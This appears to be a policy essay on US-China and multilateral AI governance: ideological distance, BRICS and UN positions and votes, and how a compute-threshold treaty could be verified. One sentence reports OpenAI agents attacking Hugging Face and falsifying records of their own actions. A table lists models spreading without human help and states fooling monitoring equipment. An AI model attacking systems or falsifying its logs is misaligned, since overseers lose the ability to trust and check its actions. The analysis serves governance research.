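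In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989*, the political scientist Mark Haas found that the greater the ideological distance between the leaders of two great powers, the more threatening each found the other. The distance mattered more than the content of either ideology. The pattern held in most of his cases, regardless of whether attackers had the military advantage or which way power was shifting. Haas's explanation is that leaders worry a rival's success will encourage their opponents at home, expect to clash with ideological enemies sooner or later, and tend to misread those enemies.

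This is good evidence that the gap between American and Chinese ideals makes each country more afraid of the other. But fear of losing can also make an agreement more attractive. In the earlier stag hunt, ideological fear could lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because the rival might win, and the value of holding back alone from 0 to −2, because the rival would almost certainly win. Joint restraint would then be worth 3 points more than a joint race, up from 2. However, a state would need to be 75 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, up from 67 per cent, before doing the same. So opposed ideals make a deal more valuable but harder to trust, and better inspections could provide the extra confidence needed.

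In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) later studied whether a common danger can bring such enemies together. In 1939 Britain, France and the Soviet Union all feared Germany and spent months negotiating a pact against it. The talks failed, and in August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Haas argues that such outcomes depend partly on the ideological distances between the states and on how vulnerable each government is to ideological change at home. A government that fears that its own people might adopt a potential ally's ideas has reason to avoid the alliance, even when it needs help.

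By this account, ideological enemies should find some kinds of AI agreement much easier than others. They could count each other's chips without exposing either population to foreign ideas, but a joint laboratory, or a shared model that answers the public's questions, would expose both. The comparison with 1939 is imperfect because Germany could offer Stalin a better bargain than Britain could, whereas nobody can bargain with an ASI that has escaped control. Still, the hope of owning one that remains under control could tempt either government to break the agreement.

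### Whose idea of safe AI?

Opposed ideals may also lead governments to mean different things by "safe" or "beneficial". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to reflect "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Both governments therefore judge a model's trustworthiness partly by its political content, and a model that met one government's standard might well fail the other's.

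A treaty requiring all AI to be safe and beneficial would bring disputes over values into every inspection. A limit of 10²⁶ training operations would avoid them, because China and the United States can count operations the same way whatever their values. Tests for dangerous abilities are closer to this limit than to a broad requirement that AI be safe and beneficial. American and Chinese scientists could agree that a model had helped design a virus or escaped its test environment, even if they disagreed about what it should tell people about Taiwan.

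People with opposed philosophies have often agreed on common rules by leaving out the reasons for them. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that thinkers consulted before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could agree on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these incompletely theorised agreements. They have limits. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, even though it was not legally binding.

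With AI, differing values would probably cause difficulty at the end of a pause. Two governments can agree to a numerical limit without discussing what AI is for. But if they agree to wait until ASI is safe, they will eventually have to decide whether it is, and they might disagree about whether "safe" means that it obeys its operators, respects individual rights or keeps society stable. A pause that ended on a fixed date, or when models passed a list of technical tests, would avoid some of this disagreement, but it might end before anyone could control ASI.

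### Do closed states hide more?

The last step in the argument is that secretive states will not let inspectors in. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War and accepted them only in 1987, in the INF Treaty, when Gorbachev was already opening up Soviet society. That timing supports the idea that a country's political system affects whether it accepts inspections.

Democracies have also resisted inspectors, as the United States did over biological weapons in 2001 and Brazil did over its centrifuges in 2004. Any country with a leading AI laboratory would have secrets to protect too. Soviet leaders who had no intention of liberalising signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 because satellites could check compliance without inspectors entering the country.

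A closed political system does create an imbalance. American journalists, courts and disgruntled employees would probably expose a large violation by an American company before long. A Chinese violation would be less likely to come out that way, so Washington would rely more on formal inspections than Beijing would. Chinese negotiators could then complain that the inspections were one-sided, even if the same rules applied to both countries.

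### A shared fear instead of shared ideals

The strongest reply is that states with different values can still restrain themselves together if they fear the same thing. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, while they were arming opposite sides in Vietnam. Neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, so they could cooperate without agreeing on what a good society is.

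Critics can answer that two governments share a fear only if both think the danger is real. By the rule in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a government should join a halt when it puts the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Two governments with identical ideals would then disagree about halting if one put the risk at 15 per cent and the other at 5, while two ideological enemies would both want to halt if both put it at 15.

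The critics are right that both governments must consider the risk high enough to justify a halt, but the two estimates don't have to match. Each estimate only has to exceed that government's own threshold. One government could put the risk at 12 per cent and the other at 40, and both could still want a halt.

Ideals still affect the threshold, which is the highest risk of catastrophe at which a government would build ASI. A government that thinks victory would save its way of life may value victory twice as highly. Catastrophe is then four and a half times as bad as victory is good, rather than nine times, and the threshold rises from 10 to 18 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 15 per cent would now build ASI, even though its estimate of the risk has not changed.

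Countries with different fears can also support the same limit on AI. A country that does not worry about losing control of AI might still support a limit that would stop two superpowers from pulling further ahead. But it would want different things in exchange, and the official texts on AI give a good idea of what those are.

### What governments ask for

BRICS is a group of eleven emerging economies: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025, BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro and adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. They wrote that all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", whatever their stage of development. They wanted easier access to AI technology and "critical components", more open-source development, and the United Nations at the centre of global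 governance.

The Rio statement has a paragraph on AGI, under a heading that calls for a "prudent approach". The leaders asked for ethical research and responsible use, and warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They did not mention loss of control or propose any limit on what developers may build. Elsewhere they called for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" and for attention to "immediate and long-term risks", but left each country to address those risks according to its own policies. The guidelines cover only non-military AI.

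Several of these demands would clash with a ceiling. A right to develop AI is hard to reconcile with a limit on developing it, unless everyone accepts the same limit. The easiest way to enforce a ceiling is to withhold chips, the critical components that BRICS leaders want countries to have. Stopping open releases of the most dangerous models would conflict with their support for open source. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a ceiling by themselves, they would bypass the United Nations.

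China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty and an orientation towards development among its principles, and calls for shared infrastructure and help for poorer countries. It also goes into some detail on safety, which the BRICS leaders did not, and proposes systems for testing and assessing risks, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. It does not propose a limit on capability either.

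At the same Shanghai conference, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that autumn. China presented the organisation mainly as a way to spread AI and coordinate rules, though it could one day host talks on restraint. A headquarters in Shanghai would make it hard for the US government to treat the organisation as neutral.

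India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration was endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), which prints the full text. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) later put the number above 90. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". Its security section recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation.

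| | Sovereignty | Access | Development | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS, July 2025 | National rules under the UN Charter | Technology, components and finance for all | Main purpose | Long-term risks in general; AGI feared as a monopoly |
| China's plan, July 2025 | A founding principle | Shared infrastructure, open source | A founding principle | Risk testing and emergency response, no limits |
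| AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Respected | Voluntary charter on sharing resources | Main purpose | Absent |
| US statements at the UN, 2025–26 | A reason to reject UN bodies | Absent | Competition comes first | Absent |

In February 2026, an American delegate explaining her country's vote objected to a UN scientific panel on AI "with sovereignty in mind", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She called the panel and a related dialogue an overreach and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. BRICS leaders also invoke sovereignty, but as a reason for the UN to take charge, because every country has a seat there.

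These governments have acknowledged catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, China, India and Brazil all signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Large groups also tend to drop whatever any member dislikes, so their joint texts can understate a member's concern. Xi spoke more plainly about keeping AI under human control in his own speech in Shanghai than BRICS leaders did together in Rio. The texts do show that few governments have been willing to put diplomatic effort into the subject since 2023.

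Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI during the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change. In his summary, the Assembly's president stressed the needs of developing countries and the danger of a new divide, though he also noted that leaders had pointed out risks.

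### BRICS is not one side

In their joint declaration at the New Delhi summit in September 2026, BRICS leaders recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). Their foreign ministers had expressed a similar view in May and also asked for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible (The Mainstream, 2026, *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*).

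The BRICS leaders also committed to respecting the "diversity of national systems and development pathways", according to the text printed in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). The group includes elected governments, monarchies, one-party China and theocratic Iran, and it adopts joint texts by keeping forms of government off the agenda. Agreement in New Delhi was still difficult, but because of a war rather than political ideals. Members first had to negotiate over differences between Iran and the Emirates about the conflict in West Asia, as Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reported.

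The members want different things on AI. Jiang, whose research centre is at Fudan University in Shanghai, groups several of them by how they deal with Western technology. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depend on it heavily and try to limit the risk of being cut off. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt look for other suppliers to depend on it less. Sanctions have forced Russia and Iran to rely on themselves.

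These positions would affect how each country saw a ceiling enforced through chips. India could lose chips it now buys. Russia would lose much less, and might welcome the United States limiting itself.

The members also mean different things by sovereignty. By Jiang's account, Brazil is mainly concerned with control over data, India with having its own computing power, and Russia with making its own chips and models. Brazil and India prefer to work through the UN system, while Russia prefers BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group in which China and Russia are the largest powers. India is also wary of dominance by any technological power, "from either East or West", so a Chinese-led organisation might not win its support even by promising everything in the Rio statement.

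At the February summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi criticised countries and companies that develop AI behind closed doors as a strategic asset, and called for AI to be a "global public good". India also launched a set of "Frontier AI Commitments", in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and leading Indian developers promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, by contrast, leading developers had promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. India's interest in jobs and languages is reasonable for a country with 22 officially recognised languages and few frontier developers, but it does not restrain the most capable systems.

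### How they voted

If political ideals decided these questions, the democracies would usually vote together and against the autocracies. They often do not.

| Date | Question at the UN | For–against–abstaining | Some positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Risks of military AI | 166–5–5 | US and Russia against |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | US and Russia against |
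| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | India for; Brazil a co-sponsor |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | China and Russia for; US against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance | 79–57–47 | Russia for; US, UK and Japan against |

A UN resolution on military AI asked states to study the dangers and set up a three-day meeting. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against it. American officials said it risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, under a different president but the same political system, and the next president could reverse the position again.

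American diplomats also opposed the resolution on nuclear command, which called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. Biden had made much the same commitment with Xi a year before, so the vote is poor evidence that the two countries disagree about human control. It is better evidence of the Trump administration's dislike of UN processes.

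WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia to approve the panel. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it. Uruguay regretted that a vote had been called, speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that includes India and Brazil. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the panel's Russian expert, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

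The panel could help with differing estimates. Its 40 experts are to report every year on what research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and governments that distrust American laboratories might believe them. But the Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, and the panel's supporters want different things from it. The Chinese delegate asked it to make capacity-building (helping countries acquire skills and technology) a "core issue".

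The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments can exchange views at these meetings, but the meetings cannot bind anyone. By November 2026, delegates were arguing about who could afford to attend the second dialogue. Zambia said that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully.

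Zambia made this point when it abstained on the Russian draft, which affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft appealed to states that wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations, according to Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). This time the United States had its allies on its side, but their complaints were not mainly about ideals. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mostly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process in advance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the countries that took part voted for the draft, so Russia does not speak for the developing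 world on AI either.

India's record on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, shows how much wording can matter. India and Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023. In November 2025 India voted for a later one, and in *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025) its Permanent Mission to the UN thanked the sponsors for trying to meet its concerns. India still wants any rules to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty body that works by consensus, so India could block whatever it disliked. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Brazil among the 31 sponsors. The full Assembly later adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6.

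Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the members of that convention met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to develop rules by 2028. They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The two countries have very different governments but a similar interest in avoiding binding limits.

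A military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 gave the same impression. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending initially signed its list of 20 principles, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, which did not include the United States or any BRICS member. More than 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. The A Coruña text was the first of the three summit texts that neither Washington nor Beijing supported, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

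The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the reluctance in Spain as a "prisoner's dilemma" between governments and their adversaries. That is a problem of interests and trust, and it would exist even between two countries with the same constitution. These votes suggest that a country's military programme and its place in the AI race predict its position better than its form of government does. None of the votes was about a ceiling on capability, so they cannot show how governments would respond to one.

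### Do ordinary people share the fear?

Public opinion on AI does not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea, which is also a democracy. The median across the 25 countries was 34 per cent.

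People in China appear to be much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online, and its sample there is more urban and educated than the population as a whole. The survey question was also not about catastrophe. Someone can be excited about translation software and still dread artificial superintelligence, and many worried Americans may be thinking of their jobs.

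A Chinese government that wanted a pause might have to explain it to people who like AI, although it does not need their votes. An American president who wanted one would have a more worried public, but would also face an industry with a great deal of money to spend on changing people's minds.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own government, while Americans were almost evenly split about theirs. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Much of the world would therefore want evidence if the two countries said they were policing each other's AI.

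## Verification among several rivals

A government that could see everything its rivals did with AI would not have to trust them, because it would learn of any breach at once and could respond. So the more each country lets outsiders see, the more verification can replace trust. Governments have usually refused to show much, sometimes even when they had no forbidden weapons to hide.

### Open enough to check, closed enough to be safe

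Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that the inspecting state can exploit. Inspections must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, without exposing so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the deal.

Suppose state B has promised not to arm and state A watches it. In each period B could pay *k* for a secret programme that succeeds with probability λ. If the programme does not succeed, A detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed. Let *S* be what the deal saves the two states together, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B complies only if

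[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. If *S* is 10, *G* is 100, *k* is 0.5 and λ is 5 per cent, A needs a 42 per cent chance of detecting cheating. If λ doubles to 10 per cent, A needs a 94 per cent chance. Inspections of AI would likewise have to become much more intrusive if research sped up, because a secret project could succeed sooner.

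B's fear of exposure sets the upper limit. If B can safely allow only inspections with at most a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no upper limit, and by this reasoning the two could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

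In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to less intrusive verification, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

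### Why AI is a hard case

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Long-range missiles look distinctive and have few uses, so they are relatively easy to limit. Nuclear fuel plants look much the same whether they serve power stations or bombs, but countries have been able to let inspectors in because a visit reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

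Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst case, in which a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies in this zone, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into it, and suggest that states regulate how countries use AI instead of what they build. However, a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

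A compute threshold avoids half of this problem. It limits large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors need to know how much computation a run used but not whether an army ordered it. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell army lorries from civilian ones. That would have cost the economy far too much, whereas a compute threshold would affect only a few developers. The other half remains, because a data centre that trains large models also holds trade secrets and perhaps military ones, which inspectors could see.

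Three reports examine how states could check compliance with such a threshold: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). All three conclude that states could do this with enough political will and, for the most part, years of technical work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of the reports.

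### Counting the chips that exist

Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. This would require access but no new technology. Chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay would show roughly how far away each chip was. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could fake a chip's location by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Chips would need better protection against tampering before rivals could rely on this method.

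Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. If inspectors found 95 per cent of the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China through 2025, the remaining 33,000 could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, assuming they could work together at a third of their peak speed. A lower threshold would be even harder to check, because a thousand missing chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days.

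Barnett expects some governments to refuse to let outsiders count the chips in military data centres. Such a government could not prove its own count to a rival, even if the count was honest. Electricity records and purchase documents might help, but they could not show how many chips were in a closed building.

### Watching the factories

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few plants make them. Inspectors could compare what leaves those plants with what arrives in declared data centres. They would need access to Huawei's suppliers as well as TSMC, since chips China makes for itself do not pass through foreign customs. Military secrecy matters less here, although chipmakers would want to protect their designs.

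Governments could also require monitoring features in every new chip, but Harack and colleagues argue that new designs would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's chips. They add that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing therefore could not be sure what an American company had built into a chip, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's.

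### Bringing large clusters into declared sites

The next step is to move all large groups of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Satellite images can already reveal the biggest sites, but they give only a rough idea of how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's high estimate for the Horinger site was nearly four times its low one. That is precise enough to expose an undeclared site of that size, but not to confirm that a declared site has only the chips its owner reports.

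If developers could split one training run among many small sites, inspectors would have to monitor many more buildings. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that splitting a run this way will lose little efficiency.

Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. For armies that must hide their computers from attack, they suggest data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, then its owner would move it to a secret location, where it would keep reporting what its chips were doing. Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative, partly because the container's signals might give away its location. A simpler version would let armies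 run finished models in containers but require all training to happen at known sites.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can work out how much computing it could do and subtract the work they can confirm. A site with 100,000 H100 equivalents has about 73 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the rest would take about 11 months to add up to a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only three or four days to reach 10²⁴, so inspections that are adequate for a 10²⁶ threshold could be useless for a 10²⁴ one.

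Harack and colleagues propose that rivals build and guard a neutral data centre together, so that they can verify what a site has run without exposing its secrets. While the original site runs, its equipment produces short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The owner later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, which uses the codes to confirm that nobody has changed it. The centre then runs tests that both sides have approved and releases only the results. This arrangement would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor of 1987.

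Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking a site's declarations and looking for activity it has not declared. Each could in principle detect violations on its own, so a state would have to defeat several to cheat without being caught.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a reliable record of their work | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
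| Network taps | Jointly checked devices record data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | A few loyal staff may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

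The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Inspectors could learn more from the first three, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification of AI in weapons. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that the monitoring tools still had to advance beyond prototypes.

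Scher and Thiergart point out that access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. One of their more promising ideas is to let chips exchange data freely within small groups of, for example, 128, but to restrict the connections between groups so severely that the groups could not train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, and the chips could still run models that answer users' questions. Barnett suggests that if nothing else worked, states could switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it. This would require almost no new technology, but the states would lose all use of the chips.

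An honest government could make a false declaration because a developer may not know everything that has run on its chips. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had falsified some records of their own actions. Inspectors would have to allow for violations that no government intended.

### Looking for hidden research

The restraint plan that Barnett examines would restrict some research to keep better methods from undermining the compute threshold. He suggests that inspectors keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if several of them vanished into a secret project. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and watching people would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

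Military secrecy is most damaging at this step. A state without a secret research programme cannot easily prove that it has none, and searching for one means inspecting the laboratories it least wants to show. States also could not verify that a rival had deleted a dangerous model, because models are easy to copy and developers make many copies during training.

### Who inspects whom

Adding more powers complicates each of these steps. If five powers all inspect one another, there are 20 sets of inspections instead of two, and each country admits four foreign teams instead of one. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of learning and passing on something damaging, the risk to each country rises from 5 to about 19 per cent.

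Each country also has different things to hide from different inspectors. India might let American inspectors into a site that it would never show to Chinese ones. Countries sometimes want to hide things from allies too. Coe and Vaynman report that between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed the weakness of British forces to France, which would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. START and ABACC each began with two parties that had similar programmes to inspect, which made it easier to agree on equal access.

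The United States and China have large intelligence services and could contribute more to finding hidden sites than Brazil, which would depend much more on what others told it. A state with good evidence may not want to publish it, because the suspect might identify the source and close it off. The others then have to accept an accusation they cannot check. They have reason to hesitate, since American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons.

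False alarms would be more frequent too. Suppose a yearly check detects 90 per cent of violations but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest states. The chance that it falsely accuses at least one state is about 10 per cent with two honest members and 23 per cent with five. If one state in 20 cheats, an accused state is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. If a second, independent check of the same quality agrees with the first, the chance of guilt rises to 94 per cent. The best way to settle a disputed finding may therefore be to apply another of the six methods, provided the same mistake or deception would not affect both.

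A suspect could refuse the second check. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so the others would not have to prove the reason for it. Iraq shows the risk of going further and treating refusal as proof of cheating. The agreement would also have to specify who decides on a response. The IAEA reports suspected violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia have vetoes.

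### Could one inspectorate satisfy everyone?

A single international inspectorate would spare each country from admitting a separate team from every rival. The IAEA is the obvious model, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines its methods one by one for lessons about AI. Coe and Vaynman note that states might distrust any such body because it could be biased or because a rival could plant spies in it, as the CIA did in Iraq.

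In 1967, West German officials raised the second fear, that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West Germany accepted inspections anyway because they would reveal little beyond its civilian nuclear programme and would show Moscow that it was not building a bomb. An AI inspectorate would be much more valuable to spies, since it could gain access to every leading developer's models.

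An inspectorate would be safer if its staff never saw the models. They could count chips and guard seals, while equipment in a neutral data centre ran the sensitive tests. But every power would have to trust that equipment. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that two rivals both trust a "tall order", and five powers would each want to examine it and approve every change. The inspectorate would probably also need tips from national intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, so the powers would still have to settle whose evidence counts.

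### South Korea, Singapore and India as go-betweens

Countries with ties to both the United States and China might do some of the verification. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the two powers cannot easily verify each other's AI, and that AI systems are too opaque to be self-explanatory. This makes trusted procedures such as audits and certificates more important, which gives influence to capable countries that deal with both powers. Tran calls these countries "technological swing states" and studies three of them.

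South Korea delays choosing a side. It obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore works with different partners on different subjects, and companies have used its 2019 AI governance framework as a template. India tries to redirect the discussion, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi by emphasising development and inclusion.

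These examples show that middle powers can win exemptions and influence standards and summit texts. None shows a country inspecting American or Chinese AI and persuading both governments to accept the result. Companies that follow Singapore's framework want Singapore's approval, whereas a state hiding a training run would be trying to deceive its inspectors. The South Korean case even suggests that a middle power would struggle to act as an independent inspector, because the waivers depended on Washington, which signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke them.

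Tran acknowledges that the three cases are selective and that the paper does not offer a complete causal theory. The paper uses ideas about networks to interpret each country's position but does not measure it. Two of the countries are also doubtful as neutral parties. South Korea is an American ally, and India has fought a war with China and would have its own stake in any limit. Singapore is the most plausible neutral party. It already has many large data centres and could perhaps host the jointly guarded one, so that neither power could seize it simply by leaving the agreement. But judging whether a superpower has cheated would require far more expertise than hosting a data centre, and much more willingness to anger one of the two powers.

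### What would end the ability to check

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. One is geopolitical change, which includes a war between the United States and China as well as the spread of AI development and the looser alignments discussed earlier. The table gives the other 14, how reversible he thinks each is, and whether he expects geopolitical change to affect it directly.

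| Development | Reversible? | Direct effect of geopolitical change |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | With difficulty | Makes it worse |
| Governments lose track of new chips | With difficulty | Makes it worse |
| States learn to fool monitoring equipment | Yes | None listed |
| Developers can train across small, scattered sites | With difficulty | None listed |
| Better algorithms need less computation | Almost impossible | None listed |
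| New kinds of AI, or models that improve by running longer | Almost impossible | None listed |
| Limits on research fail | With difficulty | None listed |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Could cause it |
| Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible | None listed |
| A model spreads and runs without human help | Almost impossible | None listed |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | None listed |
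| AI companies gain political influence | Yes | None listed |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | Makes it worse |
| Threats of punishment lose force | Yes | Makes it worse |

Algorithmic progress is probably the most urgent of these problems, and it would continue even with only two powers. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁴ in about four years at the slowest rate, or in under 14 months at the fastest. Inspectors would then have to find clusters a hundred times smaller.

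Having more powers could speed this up indirectly. In Barnett's scheme, states that refuse inspections can cause limits on research to fail, which leads to better algorithms and scattered training. Nobody can unlearn a better algorithm, even if the state later accepts inspections, so one capable country could do permanent damage by refusing inspections for a few years, especially if it published its methods.

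Having more powers would most directly speed up the spread of chips. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and each new national AI programme adds sites that inspectors would have to find. Barnett would prefer that smaller buyers rent computing power from a few large, easily tracked data centres rather than own chips. But the BRICS countries want access to critical components, and India wants its own computing power. Rising powers thus have good reason to refuse the arrangement that would make verification easiest, unless the owners of those data centres can guarantee them access.

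## Two powers first, a club, or everyone

Inspectors can only check limits that governments have accepted, and governments could come to accept them in several ways. The United States and China could write a treaty and bring in other states later. Other states could form a coalition and pressure the two leading countries. Every country could negotiate through the United Nations or a mix of smaller bodies. Or states could do without a treaty and threaten to sabotage any project that went too far.

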